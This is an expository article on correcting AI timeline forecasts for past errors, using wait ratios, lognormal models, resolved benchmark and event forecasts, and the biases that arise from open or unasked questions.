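# Correcting AI timeline forecasts with their past errors

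## Forecast distributions, errors and what recalibration changes

AI timeline forecasts are predictions of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The level that draws the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for systems that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Researchers, professional forecasters and company leaders have published predicted dates for AGI, along with many smaller predictions about test scores, mathematical proofs and particular skills. The dates for many of these smaller predictions have now passed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred.

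If a forecaster's errors mostly go in one direction, a reader can correct the next forecast for them. For example, if events keep happening in half the time predicted, the reader might halve the next predicted wait. Recalibration is the statistical term for changing a forecast by a rule estimated from earlier forecasts and their outcomes. Three methods suit AGI dates. A reader can multiply the predicted wait by the typical ratio of actual to predicted waits, fit a regression of outcomes on forecasts, or build an interval around the forecast from the spread of past errors.

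### What a timeline forecast contains

"AGI by 2047" is shorthand for a probability distribution over arrival dates. People usually summarize the distribution with the years by which the forecaster gives AGI a 10%, 50% (the median) and 90% chance of having arrived.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known survey of AI researchers, shows where such points come from. The researchers asked about high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The result, from late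 2023, was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the next round, in December 2024, the median was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the curve fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The wording of the question matters even more. In the 2023 round, the median wait was 17 years among people given fixed probabilities and 34 years among those given fixed horizons. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. They also asked when all human occupations would be automatable, which sounds like nearly the same event, and got a median of 2116. An AGI date therefore means little without its definition, and a change of wording can double the number being corrected.

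### Waits, errors and ratios

The predicted wait is the time from the day someone makes a forecast to the predicted date of the event, normally the forecast's median. The actual wait is the time from that same day to the event itself. The error in years is the actual wait minus the predicted wait, and the wait ratio is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait. If the event comes earlier than predicted, the error is negative and the ratio is below 1.

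Suppose two events each arrive two years early, one with a predicted wait of 4 years and the other with a predicted wait of 40. The errors in years are identical, but the wait ratios (actual wait divided by predicted wait) are 0.5 and 0.95, which fits the intuition that the first forecast was badly off and the second was very good. Ratios also carry over better from short forecasts to long ones, because subtracting two years changes a three-year forecast drastically and a fifty-year forecast very little. Applying the same ratio to both assumes that forecasters' errors grow in proportion to the wait, which needs to be checked against data.

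The logarithm of the ratio works better for averaging than the ratio itself. An event that takes half the predicted time has a ratio of 0.5, and one that takes double has a ratio of 2. The average of these ratios is 1.25, which looks as if events tend to arrive later than predicted. Their natural logarithms, −0.69 and +0.69, correctly average to zero.

The pace multiplier is the speed of actual progress divided by the predicted speed. If it stays constant over the whole wait, it is the inverse of the wait ratio, so progress at twice the predicted speed halves the wait.

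In 2022, the surveyed researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, puts the arrival at perhaps 2023 and certainly by 2024. The predicted wait was about five years and the actual wait was one or two, so the wait ratio is between 0.2 and 0.4. One year of uncertainty about when the event happened therefore changes the ratio by a factor of two.

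### Date forecasts, level forecasts and open questions

The Python question is a date forecast, a prediction of when a stated event will happen. So is the December 2024 survey's question about solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd gives its median answer as about 2054. Even in a date forecast, the event can lack a clear arrival date. Todd reports that an AI system seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, but mathematicians have yet to validate the result and may need several years to do so.

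Many AI questions instead ask for a level forecast, which predicts how high some quantity will be on a given date. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and the score had reached 94% by that September. Converting this error from percentage points to a wait ratio requires a history of scores that shows when AI passed 32%. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025. If Todd entered his forecast in August 2025, when he joined the forecasting panel that collected it, he expected a wait of about 16 months and the actual wait was at most four or five, so the ratio is no higher than about 0.3. The conversion treats a predicted level as a predicted date, which the forecaster may not have intended.

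An open question is one whose event has not happened yet. In the survey's 2016 round, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2061, a predicted wait of 45 years. Ten years have passed without it, so we know only that the wait ratio exceeds 10/45, or 0.22. Statisticians call this censoring. Dropping the open questions would overstate how early events tend to arrive.

### A working model of the wait

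Turning a few points into a whole distribution takes a formula. A convenient one for waits is the lognormal distribution, which says that the logarithm of the wait follows the familiar bell curve. It never allows a negative wait, it has a long tail of late dates, and multiplying every wait by a constant leaves it lognormal. Two parameters fix it: the median wait, m, and the spread, σ (sigma), which measures uncertainty on the logarithmic scale. The probability that the event arrives within t years is

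P(T ≤ t) = Φ((ln t − ln m) / σ)

where T is the wait and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, found in any statistics table. The 10% point lies at m divided by e^(1.28σ) and the 90% point at m multiplied by the same factor. With σ = 0.7 the factor is about 2.5, so a median wait of 20 years comes with an 80% range of roughly 8 to 49 years.

How well does this describe what people actually forecast? *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a study based on another survey of machine learning researchers, includes the full distribution for human-level machine intelligence from a 2019 sample. A lognormal with a median wait of 41 years and σ = 0.69, chosen to split the difference between the two tails, gives these years:

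| Probability of arrival | Survey result | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2036 |
| 30% | 2047 | 2048 |
| 50% | 2060 | 2060 |
| 70% | 2076 | 2078 |
| 90% | 2107 | 2118 |

The lognormal formula fits the middle of the survey's distribution well, and both give a 34% chance of arrival by 2050. It fits the early tail less well, giving 2.8% for arrival by 2030 compared with the survey's 5.0%. This weakness matters because readers often most want to know the chance of arrival within a few years. The lognormal is good enough for comparing corrections with one another, but its small probabilities aren't very reliable.

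### Three faults and what can repair them

A forecaster can make several kinds of error, and correcting one may have no effect on another. The differences are easiest to see with invented numbers.

If a forecaster gives five events a median wait of 8 years each, and they arrive after 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 years, the forecast distribution is too late. The median outcome is 4 years, so multiplying every forecast by 0.5 corrects the median. An error that leans in one direction on average is called a bias, and shifting the distribution removes it.

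Now suppose the same forecaster attaches an 80% range of 7 to 9 years to each event, and the arrivals come after 4, 6, 8, 11 and 16 years. The median is exactly right, so scaling would change nothing. But only one of the five outcomes falls inside the range, so the coverage, meaning the share of outcomes inside the stated interval, is 20% instead of 80%. The forecaster needs a wider distribution. Forecasters call the concentration of a distribution its sharpness, and *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) treats it as a property of the forecast alone. A sharp forecast may therefore be well informed or overconfident, and we can tell which only by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

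A third forecaster expects events A, B and C after 2, 6 and 18 years, but they arrive after 18, 6 and 2 years. The forecaster has misjudged which things are hard, and recalibration doesn't fix that. There is no average bias to remove, because the logarithms of the ratios of actual to expected waits average zero. Wider intervals would express more uncertainty but still put A first. A regression would fit a negative slope and so reverse the order of the forecaster's predictions, which three events are too few to justify.

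Recalibration can improve a forecast's probabilities without adding knowledge of what is being forecast. *On the visualisation, verification and recalibration of ternary probabilistic forecasts* (2011) reports that recalibrating one set of three-category rainfall forecasts cut the measure of miscalibration from 0.159 to 0.092 but left resolution, the ability to tell different situations apart, unchanged at 0.185. Recalibration can still be worthwhile, because a badly calibrated forecast may carry more information than a bare historical average. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) presents recalibration as a way to exploit the part of that information that is correct.

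The three methods divide the repairable faults between them. Scaling by a wait ratio shifts the distribution: the median changes and σ stays put. Regression fits the line

ln(actual wait) = a + b × ln(predicted wait)

to past cases. The intercept a shifts all forecasts, while the slope b stretches the differences between short and long waits if it is above 1 and compresses them if it is below. An empirical prediction interval takes its width from the spread of past errors, so it widens a forecast that was too sure of itself. In the worked example below, the starting forecast has a median wait of 20 years and σ = 0.7, and the corrections are invented. The regression, with a = 0 and b = 0.8, acts on all three points.

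| Wait in years | 10% point | Median | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 8 | 20 | 49 |
| Shifted: every wait × 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 25 |
| Regression with slope 0.8 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| Widened: σ raised to 1 | 6 | 20 | 72 |

Scaling and regression give nearly the same result here but differ elsewhere. For a 5-year forecast, the same regression would give 3.6 years and scaling would give 2.5. Widening the distribution leaves the median unchanged but moves the 10% point two years earlier, so a correction for overconfidence can make early arrival more likely without assuming that the forecaster was biased towards late dates.

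### Correcting the forecaster or changing one's mind

None of these adjustments requires an opinion about AI, just as someone who knows that a thermometer reads two degrees low can add two degrees without a theory of the weather. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, likewise treat forecasters as black boxes and use only their past forecasts and the outcomes. They distinguish calibration from recalibration. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Recalibration is a procedure that uses past forecasts and outcomes to produce a forecaster that should be better calibrated.

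Their method corrects a new forecast using where each past outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If 80% of past events had happened by the date the forecaster gave as 50% likely, the corrected forecast gives an 80% chance that the new event happens by its own 50% date, and every other percentage is adjusted in the same way. With few past cases this rule will fit noise, so they blend it with a smoother version and with a "null correction" that leaves the forecast unchanged. Pulling a correction towards no correction is called shrinkage. In a test on 27 influenza forecasters, the blend improved accuracy for almost all of them on targets one to four weeks ahead, and for about three-quarters on features of the whole season, such as its peak.

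Recalibration assumes that a forecaster will keep making the same kinds of errors. This can fail for influenza, where some forecasters expect too little change from week to week, so their forecasts are too low while an epidemic grows and too high once it recedes. A correction learned during growth would make the forecasts worse when cases are falling, so Rumack and colleagues train their correction only on nearby weeks of other seasons. In general, the new error must come from the same pool as the old ones, a condition called exchangeability.

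Changing one's mind about AI is different from recalibrating, and it can break that condition. Todd thinks his forecasts were too slow because he put his estimates about halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and because he misjudged how test scores climb along a logarithmic curve. He writes that he had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025. A reader who speeds up his newer forecasts by a ratio learned from the older ones would correct the same errors twice. Corrections also differ between forecasters. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months, a wait ratio between 1 and 3, so a reader would have to push their dates later.

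AGI forecasts pose a further difficulty. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that no forecast of AGI has ever resolved, and that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. Any correction to an AGI date therefore has to rely on errors in forecasts of other things. The remaining questions are how far those errors would move an AGI date and how firmly they support the move.

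## What resolved AI forecasts show about the size and direction of error

Many of the AI forecasts that have resolved are level forecasts about benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems that developers use to compare models. These forecasts are fairly easy to resolve because someone publishes the scores. Researchers have also asked forecasters to predict company revenue, public opinion and the dates of particular events, and the errors in those forecasts look rather different.

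### Forecasts of test scores

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews a contest that Steinhardt commissioned in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. About 60 to 70 people predicted the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. They were also too low on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects (57.1% forecast, 67.5% actual). Both results fell outside their 90% ranges. Their forecast for video recognition was slightly too low, and their forecast for the fourth benchmark, which tests image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures, was too high (70.4% forecast,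 66.6% actual).

Low pay might explain some of this, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. The June 2022 score was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Some forecasters did better the next year. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, and a year later the MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score of 86.4% at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Two questions are a very small sample, as Steinhardt says, but they suggest that forecasters can correct a large error within a year of seeing it.

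The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a much broader exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters, generalists with strong records on earlier questions, or experts in the subjects concerned. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, on energy and weapons as well as AI. The two groups had given these probabilities to the AI outcomes that occurred:

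| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Better language models led to all four surprises, so they are not the strong evidence of bias that four unrelated surprises of this size would be. Some of the superforecasters' error was also about what AI could already do. In the tournament's first round, they put only a 5% chance on MATH passing 55% in 2024. Steinhardt attributes this to their missing Google's Minerva model, which had just raised the record to 50%.

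The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecasts for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity ranged from $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as actually was.

Forecasters did much better in a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the end of 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers of its 421 respondents, who were mostly early in their careers and came largely through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They forecast these scores for the end of 2025:

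| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two median forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath median was close because it combined two groups of forecasts that erred in opposite directions. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the record score from 2% to 24%. The median of the forecasts entered before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median of those entered afterwards was about 10% above it.

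The newest data come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed monthly since summer 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included economists, policy researchers, computer scientists and people from industry.

Todd, who sits on the panel, has checked some of its forecasts. He predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and most panelists predicted even less. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, but AI had reached 53% a year before that deadline. Most panelists also underestimated the 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The usual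 forecast was three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seems on track.

The AI Digest respondents had predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Todd and most of the panel, who had at least six more months of information, predicted less than 40% for the end of 2026. When two groups differ this much on one benchmark, it is hard to give a single error rate for AI forecasts.

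### Turning a missed score into a missed date

As with Todd's 32%, we can convert a missed score into a wait ratio once we know the date AI first reached the predicted level. We use the forecaster's deadline as the predicted date.

The MATH contest shows how much depends on the choice of level. Minerva took the record from about 7% to 50% in a single step, and Google published the result on the very day the 2022 questions resolved. That one release carried the score past several of the forecasters' predicted levels at once:

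| Level and deadline | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7% by June 2022 | 10.5 months | 10.5 months | 1.0 |
| 21% by June 2023 | 22.5 months | 10.5 months | 0.47 |
| 31% by June 2024 | 34.5 months | 10.5 months | 0.30 |

The forecast of 12.7% looked worst when judged by level, since the actual result was 50.3%, but its date was exactly right. If the questions had resolved a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high. The other two ratios show that the forecasters expected the later gains much too late, but all three ratios depend on one event, so together they provide little more evidence than a single observation.

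Todd's long-range forecast for FrontierMath was a score of 97% in 2030. If he meant the end of the year, the predicted wait from August 2025 was about 64 months. The score reached 94% after 13 months, which is about 0.2 times the predicted wait.

But the difference between 94% and 97% matters near the top of a benchmark. Test scores usually rise along an S-shaped curve, slowing as they approach 100%, so equal gains in percentage points don't represent equal progress. One remedy is to measure scores in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of problems solved. This stretches the two ends of the scale and turns a typical S-curve into a straight line. In log-odds, the step from 94% to 97% is about as large as the step from 32% to 49%.

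The last three points could come within weeks or take years. They may never come if more than 3% of the problems have faulty answers. Strictly, the 97% forecast was still open in September 2026, so we know only that its ratio exceeds 0.2. If the forecast is still open two years later, that lower bound will rise to about 0.6.

A safer method is to estimate when Todd expected a score of 94%. A straight line between his forecasts for 2026 and 2030 reaches that score during 2030, whether drawn in percentage points or log-odds, and gives a ratio between 0.21 and 0.23. The ratio varies little because it compares two dates for the same score.

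SWE-bench Verified has the opposite problem, since its score never reached the predicted 88%. When Epoch AI pooled its runs of many different models, only 87% of the problems had been solved by any of them. With no arrival date to look up, we have to assume that progress continues at the same pace and estimate

wait ratio = predicted gain / actual gain

over the same period. Starting from 71.7%, the predicted gain was 16.3 points and the actual gain 9.2, a ratio of 1.8. Some respondents seem to have started from an older record of 55%, which gives 1.3. In log-odds, the two results become 2.1 and 1.4. A miss of seven percentage points could therefore mean that progress took 30% longer than predicted or twice as long.

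The choice between percentage points and log-odds matters less in the middle of the scale. For Cybench, the ratio is 0.57 in percentage points and 0.52 in log-odds. For OSWorld, it is 0.74 and 0.73. But when Epoch AI revised OSWorld's recorded outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, the percentage-point ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.74.

A conversion also needs the date of the forecast, which published scorecards don't always give. LEAP began in the summer of 2025, so panelists can't have answered the METR question before then, and the ratio for reaching three hours is at most about 0.6. It may be far lower, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, also includes a question on METR's time horizon. If Todd scored that question, models may have reached three hours before some panelists answered.

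### Forecasts of dated events

The Olympiad medal needs no such conversion, because the tournament asked participants for the year in which AI would win gold. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, about 2.75 years after the tournament's final round. The lognormal model of the wait lets us estimate the median forecasts from the probabilities given to that outcome. If a forecaster gave probability p to arrival by the time the event occurred, then

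wait ratio = e^(zσ)

where z is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, and σ is the spread of the forecast. For the superforecasters' 2.3%, z is −2.0. For the experts' 8.6%, it is −1.37. With σ = 0.7 the ratios are 0.25 and 0.38, which correspond to median forecasts of about 2034 and 2030. The assumed spread matters a good deal here, since σ = 1 would lower the ratios to 0.14 and 0.26.

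The timing of the gold medal was partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. By the American team coach's difficulty ratings, only one other Olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems that easy.

A more typical set of problems might have delayed the medal by a year. A longer delay would have been unlikely, because several systems achieved perfect scores in July 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a mid-year check of one forecaster's predictions. An extra year would raise the superforecasters' ratio from 0.25 to 0.34 and the experts' from 0.38 to 0.52, so both groups' forecasts would still have been much too late.

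The researchers surveyed in December 2024 made a larger error on mathematics. Their median date was 2054, which implied a wait of about 29 years. If the Millennium Prize result of September 2026 holds up, the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait is 0.06. Otherwise, 0.06 is only a lower limit.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic forecast, but for an easier event. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially assist in solving it, by 2040. Todd gave his version of the question a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off".

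People can also disagree about whether an event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, from October 2025, contrasts the statistician Nate Silver's prediction that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters with the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction of one or two. By July 2026 the Institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reports results on its own benchmark of forecasting skill. If that result counts as matching top forecasters, Silver's ratio would be 0.06 and Cowen's 0.5, using the middle of each range.

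Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that headlines overstate what the benchmark can show. The company, which employs superforecasters, says they still lead the overall table and that the questions resolved so far skew towards short-term topics with plenty of data. If the company is right, both predictions remain open.

The best-known miss in the other direction is the 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that radiology would disappear as a profession within five years because computers would read scans better than people. Ten years later radiologists are still at work, so the wait ratio is above 2. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), a piece on a conservative news site that opposes AI regulation, quotes Hinton's explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to perform more scans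 and that radiologists do much more than read them. He mainly misjudged the job and the demand for it, and he notes that regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans.

### Forecasts outside the benchmarks

The AI Digest respondents were furthest off on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Among respondents who gave an 80% range, only 58% gave one that contained the outcome, the lowest share for any question.

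This twofold error in revenue corresponds to a smaller error in time. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. If it grew at a steady percentage rate to $30.4 billion, it passed $16 billion after about seven months instead of the predicted twelve, a wait ratio of 0.6. Part of the error may come from the survey's stated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months out of date.

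Superforecasters made a similar mistake about 2026. According to Todd, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. If this forecast also dates from LEAP's start or later, the ratio is at most about 0.7. Todd's own median of $225 billion may have been too high.

The AI Digest respondents expected public concern about technology to grow much faster than it did. They forecast that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did, up from roughly 0.4%. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

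Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts predict much faster progress in useful work than is occurring. He compares the AI 2027 scenario and extrapolations of METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Inside the companies, AI completes much shorter research tasks than the extrapolations imply, and at OpenAI the gap grew between June and October 2026.

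Naam's comparison is compatible with the benchmark results, because the extrapolations he criticises started from tidy test tasks and he checks them against messier work. A forecaster can underestimate a model's next test score and still overestimate what it will do in an office. This is a serious complication for AGI dates, because definitions such as high-level machine intelligence refer to the work people do.

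### Who was too slow and who was too fast

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The 2022 tournament fits this order, since experts gave the AI outcomes more than twice the probability that superforecasters did. Murphy and colleagues found that the LEAP panel's forecasts mostly fell far short of company leaders' warnings, so the panel underestimated progress, while the leaders overestimated it by a smaller amount.

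Some records include many forecasts that were too early. The investors behind the annual State of AI Report publish predictions for the following twelve months and later grade themselves. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, of which 31 came true, 8 partly did and 20 did not. If we read each prediction as a median wait of a year, about a third have ratios above 1. The investors deliberately choose bold events, which makes such misses more likely.

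Success on these short-term questions does not show whose AGI date to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark results no more accurately than people who expected it later. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Individual tournament participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, although many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, which suit such a rule.

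The table below lists the wait ratios. The last column marks misses that drew wide attention, because people seldom talk about forecasts that came true. The five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, whose organisers fixed the questions in advance, have a median ratio of 0.94. Most of the widely reported misses are much further from 1.

| Source and forecaster | Event or level | Wait ratio | Widely reported miss |
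|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt: Hypermind, 2021 | MATH at 12.7%, 21%, 31% | 1.0, 0.47, 0.30 | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold | about 0.25 | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold | about 0.4 | Yes |
| Epoch AI: AI Digest survey | FrontierMath | 0.96 | No |
| | RE-Bench | 0.94 | No |
| | OSWorld | 0.7 | No |
| | Cybench | 0.5–0.6 | No |
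| | SWE-bench Verified | 1.3–2.1 | No |
| | Company revenue | about 0.6 | No |
| | Public concern | above 1 | No |
| Todd: his own forecasts, 2025 | FrontierMath at 32% | at most 0.3 | No |
| | FrontierMath at 94% | about 0.2 | No |
| | LiveCodeBench Pro at 23% | at most 0.3 | No |
| Todd: most LEAP panelists | METR horizon of three hours | at most 0.6 | No |
| Todd: superforecasters | Revenue of $90 billion | at most 0.7 | No |
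| Todd: AI researchers, 2024 | Long-standing mathematical problem | 0.06 if the proof stands | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute: Silver, Cowen | Parity with top forecasters | 0.06, 0.5 if parity is accepted | No |
| Townhall: Hinton, 2016 | End of radiology as a profession | above 2 | Yes |

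## Which AI questions get written, resolved and scored

Most of the wait ratios in the table above are below 1, which suggests that forecasters usually expect AI progress too late. But these ratios cover only a small part of what people could have forecast. For each one, someone had to think of a question and word it clearly enough to settle, the event had to happen or a deadline had to pass, and someone had to compare the answer with the forecast and publish the result. Several of these steps favour questions on which progress came sooner than forecast, so they can make forecasters look biased when they aren't, or exaggerate a real bias.

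### Early resolution

Suppose unbiased forecasters give 100 unrelated events a median wait of 10 years each, with a spread of σ = 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, and suppose both figures are right. The probability that any one event has happened after 6 years is

Φ(ln(6/10) / 0.8) = Φ(−0.64) = 0.26

so about 26 of the 100 have happened. A researcher who collects those 26 finds a median wait of about 4.1 years. The median wait ratio is 0.41, and the forecasters look about 2.5 times too slow even though they made no systematic error. Any event with a ratio above 0.6 is still open, so the researcher can't see it.

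The same calculation for other dates shows how slowly the distortion fades:

| Years since the forecasts | Events that have happened | Their median wait ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 26 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 81 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 92 | 0.92 |

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) demonstrates the effect by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knows the exact chance of each one happening by its deadline. When Lehmann scored this forecaster while some deadlines were still ahead, events seemed to happen more often than forecast. The error disappeared once every deadline had passed.

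This bias also appears in real forecasts. Lehmann collected 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on Metaculus by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines still to come, and all of them had resolved "yes", because a question can't resolve "no" before its deadline. Including these questions, 1.7% of the total, raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes at a given forecast probability by about 1.5 percentage points.

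The distortion is probably larger for AI, where many questions take a long time to resolve. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* covers 41 questions that asked for a date. Seven had resolved, six of them early, and five of those six came before the date by which the crowd had given them a 25% chance. Early events were bound to dominate the first few to resolve, as the analysis notes, so these seven may overstate any bias towards late forecasts. The analysis therefore also checks how many questions the crowd had expected to resolve by then. The crowd had given four questions a chance between 25% and 50%, and one of them had resolved, which is about what an unbiased crowd should expect.

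### Keeping open questions in the calculation

Lehmann's fix is to discard every question whose deadline falls after the day of data collection, even if it already has an answer. This works well for questions like "Will it happen by 2025?" but is less useful for AGI, where most of the informative questions have distant deadlines. Strictly following the rule would mean waiting decades to use the 2024 survey's forecast on long-standing mathematical problems.

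The alternative is to keep the open questions and treat the time elapsed as a lower limit on each wait. Let r be the typical wait ratio we want to estimate. For an event that happened after t years, against a predicted median of m years, the likelihood of the data contains the factor

φ((ln t − ln m − ln r) / σ)

where φ is the height of the bell curve. For a question still open after c years, we use the probability that the wait is longer than c:

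1 − Φ((ln c − ln m − ln r) / σ)

The estimate of r is the value that makes the product of all these factors largest.

In the example, the 26 resolved events on their own fit r = 0.41 better than r = 1. But if the true ratio were 0.41, almost 70 of the 100 events would have happened within 6 years. Only 26 did, so including the 74 open questions brings the estimate back to about 1. The 95% interval is roughly 0.8 to 1.2 if we know that σ is 0.8, and 0.74 to 1.35 if we have to estimate σ from the same questions.

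The repair needs a complete list of the questions, including the ones nobody has mentioned since, and a reasonable assumption about the spread σ. If we wrongly took σ to be 0.4 and used only the count of 26 events in 6 years, we would get a ratio of 0.77 and see a bias that isn't there.

Lehmann recommends asking forecasters for a full distribution over dates. A researcher can then read off the probability a forecaster gave to the event happening by any day, including the day of the analysis.

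### What people choose to ask

Handling open questions properly does not correct for the questions that no one wrote. Benchmark designers have little reason to publish a test that current models already pass, or one on which they expect no progress for decades, so new benchmarks tend to start with low scores in areas where improvement is likely. Some items may also be hard for current models because of weaknesses that the next model happens not to have, in which case early gains on the benchmark will exceed the general rate of progress.

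If the starting score is low, a forecast can also be too low by much more than it can be too high, because a record score can rise but can't fall. When the MATH record was 6.9%, forecasters predicted 12.7%, which could have been at most 5.8 percentage points too high but up to 87 points too low. Even if half of such forecasts are too high and half too low, the low ones will miss by more.

Designers replace benchmarks once models do well on them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the top models score too close together to tell apart and are near the highest score that seems achievable. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Forecasters could easily overestimate progress at this stage, as they did for SWE-bench Verified, but there is less demand for forecasts about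 a test that no longer separates models.

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models have similar scores well below the maximum. Forecasters may also have expected too much progress on stagnant benchmarks, and these may be less likely to stay in use. The study included only benchmarks with up-to-date public results, and those drawn from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports. These rules are sensible, but a benchmark on which nobody makes progress will have trouble meeting them.

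Developers can also raise a score without a matching gain in ability. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. If so, MMLU forecasts were wrong partly because forecasters didn't predict this contamination. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test data private had little effect on saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so it is hard to say how much contamination matters in general.

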